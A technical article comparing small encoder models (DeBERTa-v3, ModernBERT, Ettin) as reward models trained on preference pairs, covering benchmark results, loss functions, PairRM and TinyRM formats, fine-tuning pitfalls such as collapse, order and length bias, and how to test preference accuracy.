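DeBERTa-v3-large has 434 million parameters and ModernBERT-large has 395 million, but DeBERTa is larger only because of its embedding table, which covers 128,000 tokens compared with about 50,000 for ModernBERT. Excluding embeddings, ModernBERT-large has about 343 million parameters and DeBERTa-v3-large has 304 million, so by the usual rule of two operations per parameter, ModernBERT does slightly more arithmetic per token.

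ModernBERT-large is much faster than DeBERTa-v3-large. Warner and colleagues timed both on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On inputs of exactly 512 tokens, ModernBERT processed 52,300 tokens a second and DeBERTa 24,600. On inputs of varied length, ModernBERT kept its speed while DeBERTa fell to 12,300. The usual DeBERTa implementation pads every text in a batch to the length of the longest and spends half its time on padding, whereas ModernBERT joins the texts end to end, without padding. Sorting answers by length before batching, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, should recover much of DeBERTa's lost speed. The card's memory could also hold 770 inputs of 512 tokens at once with ModernBERT, compared with 134 with DeBERTa.

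### OpenAssistant's comparison on preference pairs

OpenAssistant's 2023 model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, gives preference accuracy for encoders fine-tuned as reward models, which benchmarks such as GLUE can't measure because they contain no preferences. The pairs used to measure accuracy include answers to questions from WebGPT, summaries from OpenAI's work on summarization, and replies in conversations from Anthropic.

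| Backbone | WebGPT | Summaries | Synthetic | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 59.30 | 68.66 | 99.85 | 54.33 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 59.07 | 66.84 | 99.85 | 54.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, first version | 61.13 | 72.23 | 99.94 | 55.62 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, second version | 61.57 | 71.47 | 99.88 | 69.25 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge | 58.67 | 73.27 | 99.77 | 66.74 |

The cleanest evidence on size comes from comparing DeBERTa-v3-base with the first version of DeBERTa-v3-large, because Microsoft pretrained both on the same text, with the same vocabulary and for the same number of steps. The large model scores 2.1 points higher on WebGPT and 5.4 points higher on summaries. Pan also found that ModernBERT's large version beat its base version by 8 points on RewardBench.

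Size alone doesn't explain the other differences in the table. ELECTRA-large has the same number of layers and the same width as DeBERTa-v3-large, but it scores 1.8 points lower on WebGPT and 3.6 lower on summaries. It barely beats DeBERTa-v3-base on WebGPT, despite having twice as many layers. Something in DeBERTa-v3's pretraining or design clearly helps, but the table can't isolate it because the models differ in both data and architecture. ELECTRA-large was trained on 33 billion tokens of different text, and it uses ordinary attention, a different vocabulary and fully shared embeddings.

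DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge, which has over 1.5 billion parameters and was pretrained to predict masked words, has the best score on summaries and the worst on WebGPT. Differences of a point or two on WebGPT may be noise, however. The model card doesn't give the number of validation pairs or any repeated runs, and if there were 2,000 pairs, an accuracy near 60% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points.

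All five models score at least 99.77% on the synthetic pairs. OpenAssistant suspects that a surface pattern reveals the preferred answer. If so, these scores measure how easily an encoder finds that pattern rather than how well it judges quality.

The largest change in the table is between two versions of the same backbone, DeBERTa-v3-large, whose score on Anthropic's pairs rose from 55.62 to 69.25. OpenAssistant's card for the later version lists Anthropic's data among the training sets, unlike the card for the first version. Adding this data made a larger difference than the choice of backbone did on any other column.

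### ModernBERT and DeBERTa-v3 on the same text

Separating the effects of design and data requires pretraining both encoders on the same text. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) did this for French in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*. CamemBERTaV2 (a French DeBERTa-v3) and a French RoBERTa had already been pretrained on the same public dataset of 275 billion tokens. They pretrained a base-size ModernBERT on that dataset with the same tokenizer, then tuned the fine-tuning settings for every model and averaged five runs.

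| French task | RoBERTa | ModernBERT | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names (F1) | 91.99 | 92.03 | 93.40 |
| Question answering (F1) | 80.39 | 81.34 | 83.04 |
| Product reviews (accuracy) | 95.07 | 95.18 | 95.63 |
| Paraphrases (accuracy) | 92.00 | 92.79 | 93.06 |
| Sentence inference (accuracy) | 81.75 | 83.28 | 84.82 |

DeBERTa-v3 scored highest on every task, although it made only one pass through the dataset and ModernBERT made more than three. Its margin was under half a point on reviews and paraphrases, and about a point and a half on question answering and inference. The narrow GLUE win that Warner and colleagues reported for ModernBERT-base is therefore probably due in part to that model's newer and broader training text.

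Pretraining ModernBERT on a trillion tokens took about 1,300 hours on H100 GPUs, whereas DeBERTa-v3 needed about 2,700 hours for 275 billion, more than seven times as long per token. Antoun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to engineering that nobody had yet added to DeBERTa, so it isn't entirely inherent in the design.

They also pretrained a second ModernBERT on a trillion tokens of filtered, higher-quality French. It learned faster but ended up hardly better, scoring 83.66 on natural language inference against the first model's 83.28. Either a model of this size gains little from more and cleaner text, or the benchmarks are too easy to show the gain. The choice of training text may matter more for preference accuracy. Pan raised a ModernBERT reward model's accuracy on chat pairs from 78.8% to 83.9% by first training it for one pass over conversations, which are sparse in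 ordinary pretraining data.

Some ModernBERT runs on question answering failed to converge, while the older designs had no such failures. ModernBERT was also more sensitive to the learning rate. One bad run is therefore weak evidence against it, and a developer fine-tuning it as a reward model should try several learning rates and random seeds before ruling it out.

*Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* also ranked DeBERTa first, but ModernBERT did less well than in the French results, only matching RoBERTa or falling slightly below it. The Latvian DeBERTa's clearest lead was on a test of commonsense cause and effect, where its answers had a correlation of 50.9 with the correct ones, while most earlier encoders scored below 20.

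Neither comparison shows how much of DeBERTa-v3's lead comes from its attention mechanism and how much from replaced-token detection, since ModernBERT lacks both. Warner and colleagues suggest adding replaced-token detection to a ModernBERT-style model, and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) applies it to compact encoders for both classification and embedding.

### Encoders and decoders trained alike

The previous section left open whether a small decoder might score answers as well as an encoder. Comparing an existing encoder with an existing decoder can't show how much the architecture matters, because their training differs in many ways. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, removed those differences with Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers and train on the same text, up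 to 2 trillion tokens, and differ only in the direction of attention and the pretraining task.

On MNLI, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3 and its paired decoder 88.2. The 150-million-parameter encoder also beat that decoder, scoring 89.2. Weller and colleagues then trained the decoders to predict masked words for another 50 billion tokens, but their MNLI scores barely changed. A converted 1-billion-parameter decoder still scored below the 400-million-parameter encoder. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found that starting as a decoder and switching to masked words usually works better than training on masked words from the start. Weller and colleagues attribute that result to the earlier study's pretraining on only 100 billion tokens, where next-word prediction benefits from learning from every token.

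Ettin also allows a clean comparison of model sizes. The encoders' GLUE average rises from 79.2 at 17 million parameters to 87.2 at 68 million, 88.9 at 150 million, 90.8 at 400 million and 91.6 at 1 billion. The gain is 1.9 points from 150 to 400 million parameters, but only 0.8 from 400 million to 1 billion. The decoders' accuracy on trivia questions, which test stored knowledge, does not level off in this way. It rises from 11.2% at 150 million parameters to 18.3% at 400 million and 29.3% at 1 billion. If encoders follow the same pattern, a larger one should help most with answers whose quality depends on facts.

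None of the comparisons by Weller and colleagues, by Antoun and colleagues, or on Latvian used preference data. MNLI resembles reward modelling in that the model judges how one text relates to another, but its texts are single sentences and its labels are much less subjective. In practice, developers also have to choose among existing models, and companies train their small decoders on much more text than most encoders get. That extra training could make up for a small decoder's three-point deficit.

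### Which encoder to start from

For English answers of a few hundred tokens without code, DeBERTa-v3-large is the better encoder to try first. It has the highest GLUE score for its size, its design does better when the pretraining text is the same, and OpenAssistant's results show that it works on preference pairs. ModernBERT-large is the better choice if the policy writes code, if prompts and answers together exceed 512 tokens, or if the reward model has to filter millions of answers of mixed length. The Ettin encoders suit a developer who wants to vary size while keeping the pretraining the same, or who wants a 1-billion-parameter encoder with a long context.

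mDeBERTa-v3, which Microsoft trained on 2.5 terabytes of multilingual text, covers languages other than English. After fine-tuning on only English natural language inference data, it scored 88.2 in English, 82.7 in German and 73.9 in Swahili. A reward model trained on English preferences might similarly lose accuracy in other languages.

The matched comparisons are indirect evidence about preferences, so it makes sense to fine-tune both large models and compare them on held-out pairs. This takes little compute. One pass over 50,000 pairs, with 500 tokens for each prompt with its answer, covers 50 million tokens. If training takes three times as long as scoring, then at the speeds Warner and colleagues measured on an RTX 4090, the pass would take about 1.7 hours for DeBERTa-v3-large and 50 minutes for ModernBERT-large.

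The speeds in the table come from the same source. They are in thousands of tokens per second, first for inputs of 512 tokens and then for inputs of varied length averaging 256 tokens. Parameter counts in brackets exclude the embedding matrix.

| Encoder | Parameters | Context (tokens) | Pretraining text | Languages | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | 71M (22M) | 512 | 160 GB, web and books | English | not timed |
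| DeBERTa-v3-small | 142M (44M) | 512 | same | English | not timed |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 183M (86M) | 512 | same | English | 70 / 35 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 434M (304M) | 512 | same | English | 25 / 12 |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | 278M (86M) | 512 | 2.5 TB, web | multilingual | not timed |
| ModernBERT-base | 149M (110M) | 8,192 | 2 trillion tokens, web, code and science | mostly English | 148 / 147 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395M (343M) | 8,192 | same | mostly English | 52 / 53 |
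| Ettin encoders | 17M to 1B | about 8,000 | up to 2 trillion tokens, web, code, science and forums | mostly English | not timed |

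## Training an encoder on preference pairs

Developers present preference pairs to an encoder in three formats. A pointwise scorer processes the two answers separately, and a joint-pair scorer processes them as one text. The fill-in-the-mask format also combines both answers in one text, but ends the text with a sentence missing the word that identifies the better answer, which the encoder has to supply.

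### The pointwise scorer

The tokenizer joins the prompt and one answer into a single sequence, with a start marker before the prompt and a separator after each text. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward models and EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, which has 184 million parameters, both take their input this way. The EvalForge model card covers failed runs as well as the successful one.

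Pooling produces a single vector $h$ for the whole sequence, usually the one for the start marker. Hugging Face's standard code for DeBERTa passes that vector through one more trained layer before the linear head. The linear head computes the score $r=w\cdot h+b$. The same network scores the chosen and rejected answers in separate passes, giving $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$.

The Bradley-Terry loss turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins, and penalizes the model for giving that outcome a low probability:

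$$P=\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^{+}-r^{-})}},\qquad L=-\log P.$$

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which gives a preference probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. The gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each score, is −0.31 for the chosen answer and +0.31 for the rejected one. Its size is 1 − 0.69, the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. Training moves against the gradient, so this step pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down equally strongly.

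| Chosen score | Rejected score | Preference probability | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A new head gives both answers nearly the same score, so the loss starts near 0.69. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has almost no effect on training, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the model gets wrong. Some of those pairs have wrong labels, and they affect training just as real mistakes do.

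In the worked step, the head's weights $w$ change in proportion to $0.31\,(h^{+}-h^{-})$. Anything the two vectors share cancels out, as does the constant $b$, which the loss therefore never trains. The gradient also flows back into the encoder through both passes, and the two contributions add up.

This training takes little computing. EvalForge's run made one pass over 60,700 preference pairs in about 1.7 hours on a single RTX 3090. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model judged the answers. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, peaked at 0.00002. The finished model ranked 70.3% of 1,987 held-out pairs correctly.

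### Scores without a zero point

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the loss. That amount can vary from prompt to prompt. For example, on a question about what causes the seasons, EvalForge's model scores the correct answer, the tilt of the Earth's axis, at −1.09 and the wrong answer, the Earth's distance from the Sun, at −2.31. The ranking is right although both scores are negative, and neither score on its own indicates whether an answer is good.

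This does no harm in best-of-n or GRPO, which compare answers to the same prompt, but it matters in filtering and routing, where a developer may want to keep every answer above a fixed score. Training does not make a score of 1.0 on a cooking question comparable with 1.0 on a coding question. A safer filter also scores a reference answer to the same prompt, perhaps one from a weaker model, and applies the threshold to the difference between the two scores.

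The differences also need rescaling before they can be used as probabilities. EvalForge divided them by 1.167, a constant it fitted on held-out pairs after training. The two answers about the seasons differ by 1.22, which gives a probability of 0.74 after the division. Dividing by a positive constant never changes a ranking, so preference accuracy stays the same.

Comparing answers to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale. Sun and colleagues used such comparisons for another reason, to get more varied pairs, and found that reward models trained on them chose better answers in best-of-500 sampling. The gain was largest when answers to the same prompt were very similar. But a gold evaluator supplied the labels, and human labelers would struggle to decide whether a good recipe is better than good code.

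### Alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss

Sun and colleagues also tested a plain classification loss, which treats the chosen and rejected answers as separate examples with the labels "wins" and "loses":

$$L=-\log\sigma(r^{+})-\log\big(1-\sigma(r^{-})\big).$$

With a score of 1.2 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the gradients are 0.23 and 0.60. The rejected answer has the larger gradient because it scores above zero, and a losing answer should score below zero. A score of zero now means that an answer should win half of its comparisons.

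In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classification loss did better above that. Real preference data probably exceeds 10%, since InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another, so the classification loss is worth trying. But those experiments used small models trained on fixed embeddings from decoders of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and an encoder whose weights all change may respond differently.

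Training on ratings can also fix the scale. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) introduces PrefBERT, a ModernBERT with 150 million parameters trained on ratings from 1 to 5. Its output lies between 0 and 1 and is used directly as the reward in GRPO. However, PrefBERT rates each answer against a reference answer, which most preference datasets lack.

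### PairRM, a joint-pair scorer

A pointwise scorer rates each answer separately, so it has to detect an error, such as a wrong dose, without seeing the answer that gets it right. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argue in *LLM-Blender* that this is a serious handicap when good models write the answers, because two short answers may differ by only a few words but greatly in helpfulness or harm. They built PairRanker, which processes both answers together. Later in 2023, the same project released PairRM, a version for preference data. Both use DeBERTa-v3-large.

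The input is one sequence with three special tokens, which mark the start of the prompt, the first answer and the second answer. To score the first answer, the model joins the vector of the prompt's marker to the vector of that answer's marker and passes the result through a five-layer network. It scores the second answer the same way. The difference between the two scores is the model's confidence that the first answer is better.

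These scores belong to the pair. If the same answer appears next to a different rival, its score can change.

Jiang and colleagues trained PairRanker with binary cross-entropy, which has the same form as Sun and colleagues' classification loss. (The formula in their paper leaves out the term that lowers the loser's score, so taken literally, it would let the model reduce its loss by raising every score.) They also tried ranking losses and found binary cross-entropy good enough. In LLM-Blender's published usage example for PairRM, a positive result means that the first reply is better. For the greeting "hello!", a friendly reply followed by an obscene one gives 1.90. For "I love you!", a hateful reply followed by a loving one gives −1.25.

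Under the Bradley-Terry loss, swapping two answers always reverses the predicted preference. A joint-pair scorer doesn't guarantee this, because an answer's vectors depend on its place in the sequence. Jiang and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the answers in the training pairs. The trained model picked the same answer in both orders in more than 90% of cases. Running both orders and combining the results removes the remaining order dependence but doubles the computation.

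PairRanker learned from BARTScore, an automatic measure of how well an answer matches a reference, and accepted only 128 tokens for the prompt and 128 for each of the two answers. For PairRM, LLM-Blender raised the limits to 1,224 tokens for the prompt, 412 for each answer and 2,048 in total. Its published code lets the answers share any tokens that a short prompt leaves unused, so with a 100-token prompt each answer can have 974. The 2,048-token total is four times the length at which Microsoft pretrained DeBERTa-v3.

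PairRM's training data comes from six datasets. Four are the sources that OpenAssistant used: OpenAI's summaries, WebGPT's answers, the synthetic pairs and Anthropic's conversations. The other two are UltraFeedback and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. LLM-Blender describes all six as human preferences, but UltraFeedback's judgements came from an AI model.

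### PairRM's results in 2023

LLM-Blender compared PairRM with UltraRM-13B, a reward model about thirty times its size, and with GPT-4-0613, OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4. The figures are percentages of agreement with the reference judgements. (For the Auto-J test, the model card lists the OpenAI model simply as GPT-4.)

| Test | PairRM, 0.4B | UltraRM, 13B | GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J pairs | 59.05 | 59.85 | 61.9 |
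| Helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) pairs | 84.62 | 83.71 | 88.69 |
| MT-Bench human judgements | 59 | 56 | 63.87 |

PairRM performed about as well as UltraRM, and its lead on the HHH pairs is only two answers, with 187 of 221 correct (84.62%) against 185 (83.71%). The MT-Bench figures look low because ties count as a third possible verdict and random guessing scores only 34%. On Auto-J, PairRM did better than UltraRM on exam questions (52.8 against 43.1) and worse on creative writing (61.6 against 67.1). One might have expected the reverse, since a small encoder stores few facts.

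These results are now mostly of historical interest, since both models the encoder was compared with date from 2023. They show that an encoder could match a much larger reward model of its time on short English answers. LLM-Blender attributes the encoder's performance to both the joint format and the training data, but the results can't show how much each contributed.

Jiang and colleagues' earlier experiments give more direct evidence for the format. They asked ChatGPT to rank answers from 11 language models, and PairRanker's rankings had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's, compared with 0.41 for SummaReranker, a pointwise encoder. In a separate test on summaries, using PairRanker to choose the best of several candidates improved a measure of word overlap with the reference by 6.4%, compared with 5.8% for SummaReranker. In translation, where candidates are shorter and more alike, the gains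 were 6.1% for PairRanker and 0.6% for SummaReranker. This pattern fits the argument for joint attention, but the two rankers were also trained differently, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

### The cost of comparing pairs

A joint-pair scorer takes 56 passes to compare eight answers if it runs all 28 pairs in both orders, while a pointwise scorer takes eight. Each joint-pair pass is also longer because it includes both answers. With a 200-token prompt and 300-token answers, the joint-pair scorer processes 44,800 tokens, about eleven times the pointwise scorer's 4,000.

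Jiang and colleagues combine the comparisons by summing each answer's confidence margins over all the others. This gives each answer a single score, but the score depends on which other answers are in the group.

They also describe a procedure that needs fewer comparisons but finds only the best answer. It keeps the current best answer and compares it with each remaining one in turn. For eight answers, this takes seven comparisons, or 14 passes if each pair is run in both orders. On summaries, this procedure gained 6.1%, compared with 6.4% for the full set of comparisons. A developer who only needs the best of n samples therefore has little reason to run all 56 passes.

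Each prompt in Jiang and colleagues' dataset had answers from 11 models and so 55 possible pairs, but they found that training PairRanker on five random pairs per prompt gave decent results. Five passes over 100,000 prompts took two days on one RTX 8000 GPU.

### TinyRM and the fill-in-the-mask format

Pan first tried to turn ModernBERT into a reward model in the conventional way, with a classification head on either the first token's vector or the average of all token vectors. She also tried labelling every token of an answer as chosen or rejected. She describes the results of both approaches as suboptimal but gives no figures. She got much better results by presenting each comparison as a fill-in-the-blank sentence, and called the resulting family of models TinyRM.

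The input opens with an instruction such as "Which response is safer?" Then come the user's request and the two answers, which carry the labels "Choice 0" and "Choice 1". The text ends with "The better option is choice", followed by a masked token. The encoder predicts that token with the same output layer it used in pretraining, and the loss is

$$L=-\log P(m=c\mid x,y_0,y_1),$$

where $m$ is the masked token, $c$ is the label of the preferred answer, $x$ is the instruction and request, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the answers. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "1" and 0.2 to "0", it picks the second answer. If that is correct, the loss is 0.36.

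TinyRM is a joint-pair scorer with an unusual head, and it needs as many passes as PairRM to rank a group. It may benefit from starting training with a pretrained output layer, whereas a new classification head starts from random weights. The format suits ModernBERT better than DeBERTa-v3, whose main network was trained to detect replaced words rather than predict hidden ones.

Pan trained two specialists each for chat, reasoning (mathematics and code) and safety, one fine-tuned from ModernBERT-base (about 150 million parameters) and one from ModernBERT-large (about 400 million). She also trained one large generalist on all the data combined. Every run made a single pass over its data in batches of 256 pairs.

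| Domain | Training pairs |
|---|---|
| Chat | 161,000 from Anthropic, 14,300 from WebGPT, 7,220 from Skywork |
| Reasoning | 54,600 from Skywork |
| Safety | 26,900 from PKU-SafeRLHF, 15,200 from Skywork |

Skywork is a collection of preference pairs for training reward models, and Pan used a version that excludes pairs overlapping with the test.

### Layer freezing and DoRA

Pan froze the lower layers of each network to preserve their general knowledge of language. An automatic search set the number of frozen layers, the learning rate and the wording of the instruction.

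| Specialist | Frozen layers in ModernBERT-large, of 28 | Frozen layers in ModernBERT-base, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 17 |
| Safety | 7 | 12 |

These numbers follow no obvious pattern. Only the top two layers were trained in the large chat model, while all but the bottom two were trained in the small one. Perhaps many settings work about equally well and the search picked among them partly by chance, in which case there is no good reason to copy these numbers.

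The reasoning specialists also used DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation), which extends LoRA, a method that freezes a weight matrix and trains a compact correction to it. *BiDoRA* (2024) writes the LoRA-adapted matrix as $W_0+BA$, where $W_0$ is the frozen $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is normally much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, which has about 1.05 million weights, a rank of 8 leaves 16,384 numbers to train. Pan used a rank of 128, which leaves 262,144, or a quarter of the full matrix, so her restriction was fairly mild.

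DoRA treats each column of the matrix as an arrow and trains its length separately from its direction. *MAP* (2025) describes the two steps, which are to scale every column of $W_0+BA$ to length 1 and then to multiply each column by a learned length $m$:

$$W'=m\,\frac{W_0+BA}{\lVert W_0+BA\rVert_{\text{column}}}.$$

A column with the entries (3, 4) has length 5. A correction of (1, −1) turns it into (4, 3), which also has length 5, so its direction is (0.8, 0.6). If training has also raised the length DoRA learns separately to 6, the final column is (4.8, 3.6). In LoRA, the correction alone has to change both direction and length. *MAP* argues that DoRA's division into columns has no clear theoretical basis, so the case for it rests on experiments. *ChainDoRA* (2026) notes that developers can merge the result into the original weights after training, so the reward model runs no slower.

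Pan reports that DoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning on reasoning but doesn't say by how much. Her best models for chat and safety used ordinary fine-tuning.

### TinyRM's results

Pan tested the models on RewardBench, which groups its pairs by domain. The overall score is the plain average of the three domains.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
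| One 400M generalist | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One 70B decoder, Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

Pan concludes that TinyRM rivals models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety. The reasoning specialist scored slightly above the 70B model, and the safety specialist came within four points of it. But the 86.4 figure combines the results of three networks rather than one, and the evaluators knew each pair's domain in advance, so they could choose the right network and instruction. A chat service would need a router to make that choice, and a request for safe instructions on mixing cleaning products might belong to two domains.

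The fair comparison between one small model and one large model is 75.6 against 91.0. The generalist scored below the 150M specialists despite being larger, so specialization helped more than the additional size in this experiment. Pan also averaged the specialists' weights into one model, but it didn't perform well in all domains.

The mix of training data may explain part of the generalist's poor result. Anthropic's conversations supplied 58% of its pairs, and reasoning data only 20%. But the generalist also scored 7.8 points below the specialist on chat, the domain with the most data, so the mix can't be the whole explanation. A developer who only needs to filter unsafe replies can train a safety specialist instead.

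A second problem, which Pan acknowledges, is that TinyRM sees both answers at once, whereas the standard RewardBench procedure has a classifier score each answer alone. The 70B model therefore had a harder task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 generative judge, also saw both answers and is a fairer comparison in that respect, though nobody had fine-tuned it on the specialists' data. Pan argues that applications can often show the model both answers. Best-of-n can do this with additional passes, but a filter that has only one answer per prompt cannot.

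Pan left ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time) to future work, so her results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the masked sentence, freezing, DoRA or the Skywork data. She also doesn't say which pairs the search used to choose its settings. If it used RewardBench, the scores would be somewhat too high. TinyRM is good evidence that a 400M encoder can learn to compare answers within one domain, but much weaker evidence that any particular part of the recipe helps.

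### Truncated answers

In 39% of EvalForge's test pairs, at least one answer exceeded the 512-token limit when joined to its prompt. EvalForge dropped pairs whose two texts became identical after truncation, but found only one among 62,688. This check misses a more common problem, in which truncation removes the reason for the label but leaves the two texts different. If one solution goes wrong at token 600, for example, the model never sees the error and learns from whatever differences remain, such as tone.

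A developer can check whether truncation hurts accuracy by measuring it separately on pairs that fit within the token limit and pairs that don't. EvalForge's model, trained at 512 tokens, ranked 70.26% of pairs correctly at that limit and 70.46% at 1,024, so truncation during scoring barely affected its accuracy. The effect of truncation during training remains unknown. EvalForge's attempt to train at 1,024 tokens, which would have taken 9 to 12 hours, crashed after eight and a half without saving a model.

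When the text exceeds the token limit, cutting the start of a long prompt usually does less damage than cutting the end of an answer. The limit should also be the same in training and in use. EvalForge found that its platform had been scoring at 1,024 tokens while rescaling with a constant fitted at 512, and it now stores the limit with the model's weights.

### Collapse to 50%

EvalForge also trained the same network on the same data with a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002, and accuracy ended at 50.98%. With 1,987 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so this result is not measurably better than guessing.

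Early in a failing run, the loss stays near 0.69, the value for equal scores, and the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers stays near zero. Testing a few hundred held-out pairs during the first tenth of the run would therefore avoid most of the wasted time. An accuracy well below 50% has a different cause, usually swapped chosen and rejected columns.

No single learning rate is safe for all encoders. Jiang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large at 0.00001, while Pan's best ModernBERT models used rates between 0.000015 and 0.000094 with larger batches. EvalForge ran each rate only once, so an unlucky random seed could also have contributed to its collapse. Whether the rate or the seed is responsible, the practical response is to restart with a lower rate and a new seed before blaming the data or the encoder.

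### Order bias

Order bias affects only formats that show both answers together. In the extreme case, the chosen answer always comes first in the training data, and the model learns to pick the first answer regardless of content. If the test pairs have the same order, its accuracy is 100%. Randomizing the order of the answers within each training and test pair prevents this.

A milder order bias can remain after shuffling, as it did in PairRanker. A developer can measure it by running every test pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Pairs of answers close in quality account for most of the changes, since Jiang and colleagues found PairRanker more accurate when the answers were further apart in quality. Pan reports no such test for TinyRM, so its sensitivity to order is unknown.

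### Length and surface cues

Labelers and AI judges often prefer longer answers, and an encoder can learn to reward length much more easily than correctness. EvalForge warns that its model favors longer, more elaborate answers even when they are wrong, a bias it traces to UltraFeedback. When one person compared 15 pairs of answers from two other models, the reward model agreed with only six of the choices. The sample is too small to distinguish poor agreement from chance, but it doesn't support the 70% measured on UltraFeedback.

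Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's bias toward longer answers. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 60% of the test pairs, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 40% of the others. Its overall accuracy is a respectable 70%. Splitting the test set by whether the preferred answer is longer reveals the bias, as does comparing the model with a rule that always picks the longer answer, which would score 60% here.

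An accuracy close to 100%, like that of OpenAssistant's encoders on the synthetic pairs, is also suspicious, because a surface pattern may reveal the preferred answer. A model learns little except the pattern from such a dataset, so it is worth testing whether the model does as well when trained without that dataset.

Some developers give the model surface features as explicit inputs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* combines a DeBERTa-v3 reward model with structured features of the text and reports a ranking score of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for a text-only baseline. Such features make a model's biases easier to inspect, but they don't remove biases in the labels.

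### Preferences that don't transfer

A model can pass all these checks and still fail on new data. EvalForge's model beat OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large, which is more than twice as large, by 70.3% to 60.1% on UltraFeedback's test pairs. But EvalForge points out that its model had trained on UltraFeedback and OpenAssistant's had not. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that was unfamiliar to both, OpenAssistant's model averaged 32.0 and EvalForge's averaged 25.3, where random guessing would give about 25.

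The source of the answers matters as well as the source of the labels. Jiang and colleagues found that their ranker did badly if the summarizer that wrote its training candidates had been trained on the reference summaries for those articles, because the candidates were then better than any the ranker would later score. They solved this by training two summarizers, each on half the articles, and having each write candidates for the other half. The equivalent precaution for a reward model is to include in its training data answers from the policy it will score, written for prompts that the policy was not trained on.

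## Testing preference accuracy

A reward model can do well on preference pairs from its own training sources and fail on pairs from elsewhere, as EvalForge's did, so a developer needs to test an encoder on both.

### Held-out pairs and disagreement among labelers

The test that takes fewer resources uses held-out pairs, which the developer sets aside before training. Setting aside whole prompts is safer than setting aside single pairs. A labeler's ranking of four answers to one prompt yields six pairs. If a random tenth of all pairs goes into the test set, nearly every test pair shares its prompt and one answer with a training pair, which makes the measured accuracy too high.

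Accuracy on held-out pairs also has a ceiling well below 100%. Lambert and colleagues put it between 60 and 70% for Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's summaries, because people disagree about which answer is better. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer the warm reply to the panicking speaker and 20% prefer the blunt one. The test label comes from one labeler, so even the best possible model, which always picks the majority's choice, is right only 80% of the time.

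The ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which labelers agree with each other. In the example, two randomly chosen labelers agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while the ceiling is 80%. For a whole dataset with average agreement $A$, the ceiling $C$ lies in the range

$$A\;\le\;C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling on preference accuracy for their labels is between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 83.6% if opinion divides in the same proportion on every pair, and 72.6% if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

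If the figures of 60 to 70% are agreement rates, the true ceilings could be as high as 72 to 82%. The tables in Lambert and colleagues' paper also suggest ceilings above 70%. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gets 75.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs right, and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large gets 76.7% of the summary pairs. A developer can narrow the range for a new dataset by having several people label the same few hundred test pairs.

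### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Lambert and colleagues also ran reward models on older preference sets, some of which had supplied the models' training data. OpenAssistant trained its DeBERTa on Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's summaries. Its listed training data did not include the Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP), in which votes on Reddit comments decide the preferred answer.

| Reward model | Anthropic, helpful | Summaries | Anthropic, HHH | SHP |
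|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large, 0.4B | 70.9 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 33.8 |
| PairRM, 0.4B | 64.8 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 58.7 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 63.6 | 64.6 | 81.9 | 61.6 |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.9 | 69.4 | 79.6 | 75.8 |

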